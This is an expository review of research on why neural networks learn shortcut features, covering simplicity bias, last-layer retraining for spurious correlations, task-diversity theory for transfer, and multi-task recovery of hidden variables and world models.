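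The core feature was right 90% of the time in every condition. When the shortcut was equally predictive, networks relied more on whichever feature had the larger multiplier. When the shortcut's multiplier was large enough, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. With a multiplier ratio of 64 to 1 and a shortcut that was right 85% of the time, deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut than shallow ones.

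Models with no nonlinear layer were almost unbiased, but the bias persisted with a single hidden layer. The linear result differs from the two-feature calculation above because both features in that calculation were perfect, so any split of the weight between them fitted the data, and the head start determined the split. Here both features are sometimes wrong, so some avoidable error remains until the weights are close to the best ones, and a linear model trained for long enough will correct its early bias.

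Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for very wide two-layer networks. Let a be a feature's multiplier and μ the distance of its class averages from zero, which grows with predictivity. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ ≈ 1.28 and 85% to μ ≈ 1.04, so the network favors the less predictive feature once its multiplier is only about 1.24 times as large as the other's. However, the difference first appears in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure, and the derivation simplifies the network considerably, so the rule predicts the direction of the bias but provides little information about its size.

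A feature in an image can be more available simply because it covers more area. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label, and a ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape, even when the smaller one predicted better. Models rely on backgrounds partly because they cover so much of the image. On Waterbirds, Hermann and colleagues improved accuracy on birds against the wrong background by enlarging the birds, deleting patches of background, or removing the background's colour.

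The two properties are harder to separate outside the laboratory. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured a shortcut's availability in a trained model and found that it rose as the shortcut became more predictive. *Position* (2026) reviews evidence that networks learn simple statistics of their data before complex ones, but raises the possibility that networks actually favour frequent patterns, which are often simple in natural data.

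It is also unclear how far the optimiser is responsible. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which untrained networks with random weights computed unusually simple functions because of their nonlinearities. The effect of depth also suggests that the architecture plays a part. Gradient starvation requires some features to be easier than others at the start, and the architecture helps determine which features are easier.

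### Easy features also dominate when nothing competes

In all these experiments, the features compete to predict one label. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, removed the competition by giving each feature its own output. Their simplest network received 32 binary inputs and had two targets. The easy target was the value of one input, and the hard target was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The targets were independent, so learning one did not reduce the error on the other, and the network learned both perfectly.

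The easy feature still accounted for far more of the variation in the last layer before the outputs than the hard one did. When the experimenters reduced that layer to its two main directions of variation, they could still decode the easy feature as accurately as before, but their accuracy on the hard one fell to chance.

Part of the gap between the easy and hard features came from the order in which the network learned them. If it learned the hard target first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still took up more of the representation. The rest of the gap seems to arise because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, which spreads it over many intermediate quantities. When the hard target had been learned first and Lampinen and colleagues counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs, the gap disappeared. A feature present in 10% of examples also took up less of the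 representation than an equally difficult one present in half of them.

This matters for reuse because variation in a representation acts like the multiplier in Hermann's experiment. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the finished representation to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. So a simplicity bias in the first round of training can carry over into the next, even if the first network learned everything it was trained to learn.

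The easier feature does not always dominate. ResNets that classified single objects learned colour first but came to represent shape more strongly, and some combinations of optimiser and regularisation slightly favoured the hard feature by the end of training. *Representation biases* (2025) nonetheless points to similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data.

### When the success of a shortcut helps

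Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found a case where a more reliable shortcut made the intended rule easier to learn, the opposite of what starvation suggests. They trained small transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to say whether the sum of five integers was odd. The shortcut was whether the largest integer was odd. They varied how often the shortcut gave the right answer in the training data, then tested the models on sequences where it always gave the wrong one. The table gives the share of 30 runs that got every test sequence right at some point in training.

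| Training examples where shortcut and label agree | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

The smaller model behaves as starvation predicts, and the larger one does the reverse. The gradient formula suggests why. If the shortcut gives a margin of 4 on examples where it is right, the factor in the formula is 0.018 for those examples. On the exceptions, the margin is −4 and the factor is 0.982, so each exception produces about 55 times as much signal as an ordinary example. Even with nine ordinary examples for every exception, the exceptions together produce about six times as much signal as the ordinary examples. In the trained models, Chou and Hoang measured ratios of roughly 9 to 17 at 90% agreement.

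That signal isn't sufficient by itself, since the one-layer model had a ratio of about 9 and never found the rule. The result also isn't always stable. With stronger weight decay, 21 of the 30 larger models found the rule, but 15 of those lost it again. Starvation can't explain the larger model's failure at 50% either, because the shortcut carries no information there. Still, the experiment shows that starvation depends on a lack of exceptions that the network can learn from. The stacked images contained no exceptions, and the networks memorised the ones in the blurred dataset.

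Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict when a network will switch to the harder feature. They compare it to someone who must transmit the training labels in as few bits as possible, and who has to pay both for describing a rule and for correcting its mistakes. Let L be the length of the rule in bits, D the average number of extra bits per label that its errors cost, and N the number of examples. The total is L + N·D, and the harder rule becomes cheaper once N exceeds

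N\* = (L_hard − L_easy) / (D_easy − D_hard).

If the harder rule takes 3,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per example, the switch to it comes at 30,000 examples. If the easy rule is also perfect, the harder rule saves nothing and the switch never comes, as with the stacked digits. Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured digits, varying how reliable and how complex the features were. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, although the networks switched gradually. In the blurred dataset of Shah and colleagues, either there were too few examples for the switch or training failed to find the rule that needed fewer bits in total.

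### What this implies for added tasks

If starvation is the problem, a new training target helps only where the easy feature fails to predict it. Suppose the bird network gets extra outputs that share its representation and count equally in the loss. Ten of them predict details of the scene, such as whether there are waves or sand, and the background gives each a margin of 4. Each contributes a factor of 0.018 to the signal for other features, for a total of 0.18. A single target that the background cannot predict, such as whether the beak is hooked, contributes 0.5. Matching that would take about 28 scene targets, and the comparison would be fair only if those targets also depended on the bird in some way.

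On this view, the number of targets therefore matters little unless predicting the new ones requires the missing feature. A question about beaks encourages the model to represent beaks but may not help it represent wings. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, the model learned a hard feature perfectly when the feature had its own independent target, which is consistent with the first half of the prediction. The experiment also showed that such a feature may still occupy only a small part of the representation. More varied data for the existing target can also encourage the model to learn the harder feature. If more diverse scenes make the background less reliable, so that the harder rule saves 0.3 bits per example instead of 0.1, the switch in the example above comes at 10,000 examples.

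Changing the seed, however, should not help much if every run finds the same easy feature. Shah and colleagues combined independently trained networks and found that the ensembles still ignored the complex features completely. This is hard to reconcile with the large gains that Zhang and Bottou got from joining networks, unless the two experiments involve different kinds of missing feature. ImageNet probably has many features of similar difficulty, and each run learns some of them, whereas the stacked images have one feature that is far easier to learn than the other. Shah and colleagues similarly suggest that ordinary ensembles improve by pooling several simple, noisy features.

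Results in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) fit this reading. Yunis returned to the stacked images and trained networks in successive rounds, using a modified form of gradient descent meant to push each round towards new features. The middle layers of networks from later rounds held substantially more information about the photographs. But when Yunis used the method to build joined networks for ordinary transfer tests, they did no better than networks that differed only in their seeds.

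### Simplicity bias as a cause of good generalisation

The main objection to this view is that simplicity bias is thought to help networks generalise. Large networks have enough weights to memorise random labels, yet they usually do well on new data, and a common explanation is that training steers them towards simple rules. If that explanation is right, it would be odd for the same bias to cause deep learning's failures.

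Shah and colleagues reply that the same bias can help on data like the training set and hurt when the distribution shifts. A network that reads only the digits classifies new stacked images of the same kind perfectly, and it fails only when the digits no longer predict the label. Pezeshki and colleagues likewise describe starvation as useful regularisation when the dominant features remain predictive in the test data. The result on the blurred dataset is hard to reconcile with either account, because the bias lowered accuracy there by five points without any distribution shift.

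Marty and colleagues found a case in which the bias towards simple features protected a network from a shortcut. They added small watermarks to the digits, drawn from a different set of patterns in each environment. Together with colour, the watermarks predicted the label better than the digit did, but a network had to memorise many arbitrary patterns to use them, so the digit, which was the intended feature, was also the simpler one. Networks trained on a moderate amount of data relied on the digits, but with more data they switched to the watermarks and became less robust.

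The bias is towards features that are easy to learn, so it helps only if the intended feature is also the easy one. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) varied the strength of the bias in current image models and found that the best strength differed between tests. Probably no single strength suits every task. In the hair-colour experiment, weakening the bias raised accuracy on the worst group by 43 points but lowered average accuracy by three.

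## The view that features survive and only the classifier takes the shortcut

The experiments with stacked digits and vehicles did not show whether the networks lacked features for vehicles or had them but gave them almost no weight. If the networks had them, only the last layer needed repair. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argued that this is often true, even for networks that seem to depend heavily on a shortcut.

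### Birds without backgrounds

Their simplest evidence comes from Waterbirds. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on versions of the dataset in which the background matched the bird more or less often. They then tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds cut out and placed on plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the network handles worst. (On grey, the groups differ only in the type of bird.)

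| Background matches bird in training | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row was trained on Waterbirds with no examples of birds on the wrong background, and it misclassified most of the worst group. But on images with no background, it recognised birds about as well as the network trained on balanced data.

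Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's score for a whole image is roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose the bird adds 2 to the score for the right answer, and the background adds 3 when it matches the bird and subtracts 3 when it doesn't. The total is 5 on a matching image, 2 on a plain grey background and −1 on a mismatched image, which the network gets wrong. If the background counted for 1 instead, the mismatched image would score +1 and the network would get it right, with no change to how it recognises birds.

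They also reversed the task, training the network to classify the background, with the bird as the spurious cue. With 95% agreement between bird and background, worst-group accuracy was 77.4%, so the spurious cue reduced accuracy nearly as much as it had in the original task. This counts somewhat against the idea that backgrounds are simply the easier feature, although pretraining on object recognition may make birds unusually easy for the network to recognise.

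### Refitting the last layer

If the weights are the problem, fitting new ones should solve it. The procedure, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting, is short:

1. Train the whole network on the original, unbalanced data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer, freeze the rest, and compute the features Φ(x) of a small set of held-out examples.
3. Keep every example from the smallest group and randomly drop examples from the others until all groups are the same size. The background now carries no information about the label.
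4. Fit new weights w to these n examples by minimising (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(w·Φ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|. The second term pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero, and λ sets how hard it pushes.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random draws and average the weights.

This amounts to a linear probe for the original task, fitted on data where the shortcut doesn't pay.

Kirichenko and colleagues tried it on four benchmarks. One is CelebA, the celebrity photographs from the hair-colour experiment, where gender is the spurious cue. Two of the four use text. In MultiNLI, the model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and the spurious cue is words such as "never". In CivilComments, it detects toxic comments, and the spurious cue is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims. The table also includes Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, which trains the whole network to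 reduce the loss on the worst group and needs a group label for every training example.

| Benchmark | Worst group before | Worst group after refitting | Worst group, Group DRO | Average before | Average after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
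| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Refitting one layer did about as well as Group DRO on three of the four datasets. Average accuracy fell because the average weights each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut helps.

Two further results make it unlikely that the balanced examples taught the network something new about birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained every layer from scratch on the balanced Waterbirds images, worst-group accuracy was 35.6%, compared with 93.1% when they retrained only the last layer, so there were far too few images to learn features from. They also tried eight combinations of settings for the original training. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before they refitted the last layer, but only from 88.0% to 93.1% afterward. The settings evidently affected how the last layer weighted the features much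 more than they affected the features themselves.

Refitting works less well when the intended feature is much harder to learn than the shortcut and the training data contain no exceptions. When the digits in the stacked images always matched the vehicles, a vehicle probe did no better on the network's features than on those of a network trained only to classify digits, which gave 61.4%. When 1% or 5% of the training images were exceptions, the probe came much closer to a network trained only on vehicles, though Yang and colleagues interpret the remaining gap as evidence that features were lost. Refitting also only partly corrects a reliance on texture. On images whose shape and texture conflict, an ImageNet network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

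### Do methods built for robustness learn better features?

Group DRO trains the entire network, but it seems to succeed mainly by finding a good last layer. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) refitted the last layer of networks trained in different ways. On Waterbirds, ordinary training scored 68.8% on the worst group and Group DRO scored 90.6%. After refitting, the scores were 91.1% and 90%. Across six image and text datasets, no robust method kept an advantage of more than one or two points after refitting. Refitting also didn't improve the best Group DRO networks, except on one dataset where it helped the network adjust to newer images.

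Refitting the last layer also shows whether other training choices affect the features or only the last layer's weights. On CelebA, networks trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting and the highest after it. Weight decay apparently made the last layer less dependent on gender without improving the features, which fits Zhang and Bottou's finding that weight decay can make a network's features less useful elsewhere. On satellite images, however, some weight decay helped. Stopping training early often improved the accuracy of the robust methods but made little difference after refitting.

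The choice of pretrained network mattered much more. ConvNeXt Large, a newer image network pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet and then on the usual one, reached 97.2% on the worst group of Waterbirds after ordinary training and refitting the last layer. Izmailov and colleagues then skipped training the network on Waterbirds and fitted only a last layer to the pretrained features. The ResNet-50 still reached 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when the network was also trained on Waterbirds. A version of ConvNeXt Large pretrained only on the bigger ImageNet reached 94.0%, compared with 94.3%. The bigger ImageNet includes many of the same bird species among its categories. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that Waterbirds should not be a main test of feature learning.

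This weakens the earlier evidence considerably. The network trained on perfectly matched backgrounds already had features for birds and kept them. It probably did not learn them from Waterbirds, where they offered no advantage. When Kirichenko and colleagues started from random weights, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 6.9%, and refitting raised it only to 53.9%. On CelebA, which has far more images, refitting raised the accuracy of a network trained from scratch from 39.8% to 85.0%, close to the pretrained result. The view therefore doesn't depend entirely on pretraining, but with a few thousand images and a strong shortcut, ordinary training may never build the features that refitting needs.

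### New domains

A shortcut is only one way for data to shift. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, asked the same question about domain generalisation, in which a network trains on several kinds of image, such as photographs and paintings, and must then classify a kind it has never seen, such as sketches. They trained a pretrained ResNet-50 on the training domains only and froze its features. Then they deliberately cheated, fitting the last layer on labelled examples from the unseen domain as well. (They tested on different images from that domain.)

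Accuracy was roughly 10 to 15 points higher than with the best existing methods. It usually came close to that of a network trained end to end with the same forbidden data, although a gap of about 5 points remained on a few domains. A new last layer could not have helped this much if ordinary training had produced features that worked only on the training domains.

Rosenfeld and colleagues repeated the cheat on the pretrained features, before any training on the task, to address the objection that a linear classifier can fit almost anything given enough features. The pretrained features did not ensure good performance, so the training domains must have contributed something that carried over to the new domain.

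Cheating shows what the features make possible, but it requires labels from the new domain. To find the right weights without those labels, Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed rescaling the features of each training domain so that all have the same variance and none are correlated, then fitting one classifier to all the domains. On Office-Home, a benchmark with four domains, this improved on an ordinary last layer by about 3 points in each domain, much less than the typical gain from cheating.

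### Last-layer methods in 2025 and 2026

Last-layer retraining is now a standard tool. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes it as the state-of-the-art approach to group robustness and builds on it. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), it is a baseline and scores 92.3% on Waterbirds, compared with 91.6% for Group DRO. Recent work has focused on why it works and what limits it.

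Some earlier results suggested that refitting helps even when the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that neural collapse was the cause, but found no strong sign of it within the usual length of training. They then held the amount of data constant and varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for training and refitting. Refitting gave significant gains only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. The earlier successes had come from hidden improvements in balance, for example through a loss that gives more weight to examples the network gets wrong, or from comparison with a poorly trained network.

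A refitted last layer also scored about as well as a whole network trained on data with the same balance. This is good evidence that balanced data mostly improve the last layer's weights, at least in pretrained networks like those Hill and colleagues used. The repair also depends on information that was not in the original training set.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, partly avoid the need for that information. They show that a linear classifier has a simplicity bias of its own. Let λₖ be the variance of the representation along direction k, and vₖ the amount of variation in the output that the classifier draws from that direction. The usual penalty on squared weights then equals

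Σₖ vₖ² / λₖ.

A direction with nine times the variance of another needs only a ninth of the squared weight to have the same effect on the output. This would explain why the new classifiers that Lampinen and colleagues trained relied mostly on easy features, which had higher variance. Whitening rescales every direction to the same variance, which removes this advantage. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points without background labels. On MultiNLI, it made no significant difference, perhaps because negation words are not an especially simple feature there.

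Other limits come from the way a network combines its features. Many image networks compute each feature at every position in the image and then average over positions. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) found that on the stacked images a feature often responds to the vehicle in one place and the digit in another, so the average mixes the two and the last layer can't keep one without the other. The share of the network's output that depended on the vehicle was 69.9% after ordinary training and 81.6% after refitting the last layer. It rose to 95.2% when they also replaced the averaging with a small trained module that chooses which positions to use. The network therefore contained the information about vehicles, but one step before the layer that refitting changes.

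Chew and Wang's main experiments started from random weights. Refitting still raised minority-group accuracy on all six benchmarks, by 5 to 23 points, even though the ordinary networks had the balanced examples mixed into their training data. The gain on Waterbirds was only 6 points.

Waterbirds may be becoming less useful for testing current models. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) reports that three kinds of pretrained model, DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP, did not seem to pick up the background shortcut, and drops the dataset from its evaluation for that reason.

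### What a few labels can repair

On this view, limited supervision does less damage than it appears to. One label per image is enough to build or preserve useful features, and a few well-chosen labels at the end can correct how the network uses them. The last layer, where this correction is made, needs only about 2,000 weights for a yes-or-no question, compared with 23.5 million in a ResNet-50. But to choose those labels, someone has to know or infer which cue is spurious and collect examples where it fails. Hill and colleagues' results suggest that more labels of the original kind would not be enough.

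Nearly all of this evidence concerns distribution shift, because the refitted layer performs the same task as the one it replaces. For a new task such as classifying wing colour, refitting the layer on balanced labelled examples can't help if the representation lacks the features the task needs.

A few measurements do involve a change of task, and they are less encouraging. Izmailov and colleagues tested how well a linear classifier could predict the spurious cue from the features. On CelebA, training on hair colour made gender harder to predict in many networks, even though gender helps to predict hair colour in that dataset. Waterbirds and the satellite images showed no consistent trend. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a last layer for hair colour on balanced data, directly on ImageNet features, and reached 73.1% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 88.3% when the network had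 first trained on CelebA. Izmailov and colleagues reached 88.3% without that training by using a much larger pretrained network, so the gap depends heavily on what the network learned in pretraining.

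## The view that enough different tasks force a general representation

A fourth view is that a representation is narrow because its training tasks were too similar. Training favors keeping a feature that some task requires, so a set of tasks that together require every feature should prevent a narrow solution. Theorists have formalized this idea, and in their results the directions the tasks cover matter more than the number of tasks.

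### A shared representation with separate heads

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, consider t training tasks that share one representation h, which turns an input x into r numbers. Each task j has its own head f_j, a function that turns those numbers into a prediction, and the task's labels are f_j(h(x)) plus noise. In the bird example, h might compute shape, wing colour and beak, and each head would weigh the three differently. All tasks draw their inputs from the same distribution.

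In the first stage, the learner chooses the representation and the t heads that together give the lowest average loss on n examples of each task. In the second stage, it freezes the representation and fits a new head to m examples of a new task. With linear heads, the second stage is a linear probe.

The learner never sees h itself, only answers that depend on it through the training heads. A wrong representation h′ can therefore survive the first stage if the heads ignore whatever h′ gets wrong. Task diversity measures how well the training tasks expose such errors. Suppose h′ replaces h and every task gets the best head for h′. Let avg(h′) be the resulting extra loss averaged over the training tasks, and worst(h′) the extra loss on whichever new task suffers most. The training tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse if, for every h′ that the learner could have chosen,

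worst(h′) ≤ avg(h′)/ν + ε.

If ν = 1 and ε = 0, a flaw in the representation raises the loss on any new task by no more than it raises the average loss on the training tasks. If ν = 0.01, a flaw that adds 0.001 to the average training loss could add 0.1 to the loss on a new task. The constant ε allows for some added loss on new tasks even when training was perfect.

From this definition, Tripuraneni and colleagues derive a bound on the expected loss on the new task, beyond what the true representation and head would incur. Leaving out ε, constants and logarithms, it is

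(1/ν) · √[ (C(H) + t·C(F)) / (n·t) ] + √[ C(F) / m ].

C(H) measures the flexibility of the family of possible representations, and C(F) measures that of the heads. For simple families, each is roughly the number of adjustable weights. The first term is the error that an imperfect representation causes on the new task. Training must fit one representation and t heads to n·t examples, and 1/ν multiplies the remaining error. The second term is the error from fitting the new head to only m examples.

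A learner that ignored the training tasks would have an error of about √[(C(H) + C(F))/m]. If complexity is measured by the number of weights, m would have to be large compared with the number of weights in the whole network for this error to be small. If the learner already had a good representation, m would only need to be large compared with the number of weights in the last layer.

A 2016 bound by Maurer and colleagues shrank only as the number of tasks grew, however many examples each task had. In the newer bound, the first term goes to zero as the number of examples per task grows, even if the number of tasks stays fixed. Training on a few tasks with plenty of data is closer to how engineers pretrain, and the newer bound implies that this can be enough, but only if the tasks are diverse.

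### Why adding tasks can lower diversity

With linear heads, diversity becomes a short calculation. Each head is a list of r weights, α_j, and the prediction is α_j·h(x). Suppose that the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, that the loss is the squared error, and that a learned representation lacks one direction v of length 1. A task with head α then loses (α·v)². Averaged over the training tasks, the loss is

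(1/t) Σⱼ (αⱼ·v)² = vᵀMv, where M = (1/t) Σⱼ αⱼαⱼᵀ.

If the representation lacks v, a new task whose head is v has a loss of 1. The most dangerous direction to lack is the one whose absence raises the training loss least, and that increase is the smallest eigenvalue of M. Tripuraneni and colleagues measure task diversity by this eigenvalue in the linear case and prove that ν is at least a constant multiple of it.

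Suppose the representation has three axes: shape, wing colour and beak. If each head has length 1 and lies along one of these axes, M is diagonal, and each eigenvalue is the share of tasks whose heads lie along the corresponding axis.

| Training heads | Tasks | Eigenvalues of M | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One on shape, one on wings | 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0 |
| One on each axis | 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 |
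| Ten on shape, one on wings, one on beak | 12 | 10/12, 1/12, 1/12 | 1/12 |

In the first row, none of the training tasks depend on the beak, so a representation that replaces it with an arbitrary feature fits them equally well, even with more data. The last row adds nine tasks to those in the second row, yet the measure of diversity falls to a quarter of its second-row value.

The nine extra questions about shape leave the information in the other three intact, and a learner could ignore the extra nine. With unlimited data, a diversity of 1/12 identifies the representation as well as 1/3 does, and identification fails only at zero. Lower diversity does harm when data are limited. If each task brings its own n examples and C(H) dominates, going from the second row to the third doubles the first term of the bound, even though there are four times as many examples. If the total number of examples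 is fixed, the term quadruples, and the learner needs 16 times the data to return it to its earlier value. These are upper bounds, so the actual error need not grow as fast. But the effect is plausible for any learner that minimises an average, because a representation that lacks the beak now raises the average loss by a twelfth instead of a third.

Tasks with different names can also have heads that point in nearly the same direction. With two features, two heads that each lie 5° from the same axis, on opposite sides, give a smallest eigenvalue of about 0.008, compared with 0.5 for perpendicular heads. Adding tasks does help if their heads are drawn at random from a distribution that spreads evenly over all directions, because a large enough sample will very probably cover the space well.

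However, for heads of length 1, the eigenvalues of M add up to 1, so the smallest can be at most 1/r. This limit is 1/3 for three features and 1/2,048 for a representation as wide as ResNet-50's, if the tasks need all 2,048 dimensions.

Separate heads matter as well, because pooling varied data for a single classifier is not the same as training on varied tasks. In the four-point example of Yang and colleagues, one classifier handled a mixture of four distributions, and the network could discard φ₂ without making more errors. If each distribution had its own head, the heads would point along φ₁, −φ₁, φ₂ and −φ₂, and the smallest eigenvalue would be 1/2. A network without φ₂ would then misclassify a quarter of the examples from P₃ and P₄, so training would strongly favor keeping φ₂. (The four distributions have different inputs, which the theorem does not allow, but the arithmetic doesn't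 depend on that.) Using separate heads does require knowing which distribution each example came from.

### One task with many classes, and heads with layers of their own

The theory requires several tasks, but the standard ImageNet network trains on only one. In *Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions*, Xu and Tewari (2021) show that a single problem with many classes can be diverse. The network's final layer has one weight vector per class, and each vector acts as a head. If these vectors span the representation space, one problem with K classes can substitute for K tasks. This agrees with the number of equations in Roeder and colleagues' theorem.

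The guarantee is very loose for an ordinary classifier. It is weaker than the guarantee for a squared loss on the same problem by a factor of 2·B\*²·B⁴. Here, 1/B\* is a lower limit on the true probability of every class for every input, and B grows with the size of the network's scores. With 1,000 classes, the least likely class has a probability of at most 0.001, so the factor is at least two million. The theorem explains how ImageNet features can transfer, but its bound is too loose to give a useful estimate of how well they will transfer.

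Xu and Tewari also simulated the effect in very small networks, with four inputs and four units per layer. They increased the number of outputs in the pretraining task and reduced the number of examples to keep the total number of target values at 4,000. Error on the new task and its variation between runs both fell as the number of outputs increased.

Their negative result concerns nonlinear heads of the form max(0, w·z − c), where z is the representation, w and z each have length at most 1, and c is just below 1. Such a head outputs zero except when z points almost exactly along w, so each training task tests the representation only in one small patch of directions. The number of separate patches grows exponentially with the dimension d of the representation, so it can take on the order of 2^d tasks to cover them, or about a million for d = 20. With fewer tasks, they can construct a wrong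 representation that is perfect on every training task but fails on a new one.

This is a worst case, built from heads that are insensitive to their input almost everywhere. But it suggests keeping the training heads simple and putting the complexity into the shared layers. Xu and Tewari prove that if training tasks are diverse for simple heads, the representation also works for new tasks with deeper heads, because a deeper head can compute several simple ones and combine their outputs. In their simulations, pretraining with nonlinear heads gave no significant benefit, and using two or three layers in the head seemed to do some harm.

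### From many yes-or-no answers to the hidden variables

Task diversity ensures that a linear probe can predict a new task's answer from the representation. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* makes the stronger claim that training on enough tasks recovers the variables that generated the data. A representation is disentangled if it encodes each of those variables along its own direction, at right angles to the others.

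In the paper's set-up, the truth is a point x\* with D coordinates. The network receives t noisy measurements of it, each scrambled by a fixed nonlinear function that loses no information. It must answer N yes-or-no questions, each asking whether x\* lies on one side of a flat boundary, so that c_i·x\* > b_i. The theorem has four conditions:

- There are at least as many questions as coordinates.
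- The boundaries' perpendicular directions c_i span all D dimensions.
- The measurements contain some noise.
- The network reports the correct probability for every answer.

Under these conditions, the network's internal state must contain the best estimate μ of the point. If the outputs pass through an S-shaped function, as they usually do in classifiers, a linear probe can recover a close approximation of μ. If there are also many more questions than coordinates and the boundaries are random, the network represents the coordinates along directions at right angles to each other.

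The proof works much like finding a position from distances to landmarks. If each c_i has length 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, the correct probability of "yes" is

Φ( √t · (c_i·μ − b_i) / σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each probability therefore reveals the distance from μ to one boundary. Suppose that σ = 0.2, there is one measurement, and the questions are whether the first and second coordinates are positive. A network that reports 84% and 31% has placed the point one standard deviation above the first boundary and half a standard deviation below the second, at (0.2, −0.1). Without noise, the correct answers would be 100% and 0%, which reveal only the quadrant.

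The experimental results closely matched the theory. With two coordinates, a linear probe trained on three quadrants explained a median of 96% of the variation in the fourth, compared with 97% when trained on all four. With more coordinates, results were poor when there were fewer questions than coordinates. Small versions of GPT-2 did almost perfectly once there were as many questions as coordinates, while recurrent networks improved more gradually. Adding noise during training improved the representation, even as accuracy on the training questions dropped to the low 90s.

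Earlier evidence from images is consistent with this but less clear. In *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021) took three sets of simple rendered scenes with known factors, such as colour and position, and generated ten random tasks from the factors of each set. Networks trained on all ten tasks scored higher on nearly every measure of disentanglement than untrained networks or networks trained on one task. A decoder could also reconstruct the images fairly well from the ten-task representation but very poorly from a single-task one. These networks had four-layer heads, so Xu and Tewari's worst case evidently does not arise for every nonlinear head. It was unclear whether disentangled representations improved performance on the tasks, because results varied between datasets.

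The condition about probabilities is demanding in practice. In a clear photograph of a duck, the right probability of "waterbird" is close to 100% whatever the duck looks like, so the answer provides little information about the values of the image's hidden variables. The theorem extends to imperfect networks. If their errors average to zero and are independent between tasks, the error in the recovered point shrinks roughly as 1/√N. Shortcuts violate the independence assumption, because a network that answers fifty questions about birds partly from the background makes related errors on all fifty, and these errors do not cancel.

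### Goals that require a world model

The same argument exists for agents, which act rather than classify. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′|s,a). They define a world model as an approximation of all these probabilities.

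The agent receives a goal and chooses actions. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences, and n is its depth. The agent need not be optimal. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such an agent can work out an estimate P̂ from its choices alone, with

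|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For a probability of 0.5, an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 101 gives an error of at most 0.075. A much worse agent, with δ = 0.9, gives about the same accuracy if it can handle goals of depth 1,001. The error bound is larger relative to the probability for rare events. When P = 0.001, the first agent's bound is about 0.005, five times the probability, so the agent may contain almost no information about them.

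In the proof, the agent chooses between bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 30% of the time. Before its next 100 pushes, the robot must take action A to bet that at most k of them will succeed, or action B to bet that more than k will. A competent robot takes B if k is 10 and A if k is 50. It switches when k is near 30, which reveals the probability that a push succeeds.

Even an unlimited variety of immediate goals can't replace goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues also consider goals that the agent must reach immediately after its first action, and prove that even an agent that is optimal for all of them need not have a world model. Its choices imply no limits on any transition probability beyond the trivial ones of 0 and 1, because a one-step choice requires only ranking the actions. If one action succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%, the right choice is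 the same as if they succeeded 9% and 8% of the time.

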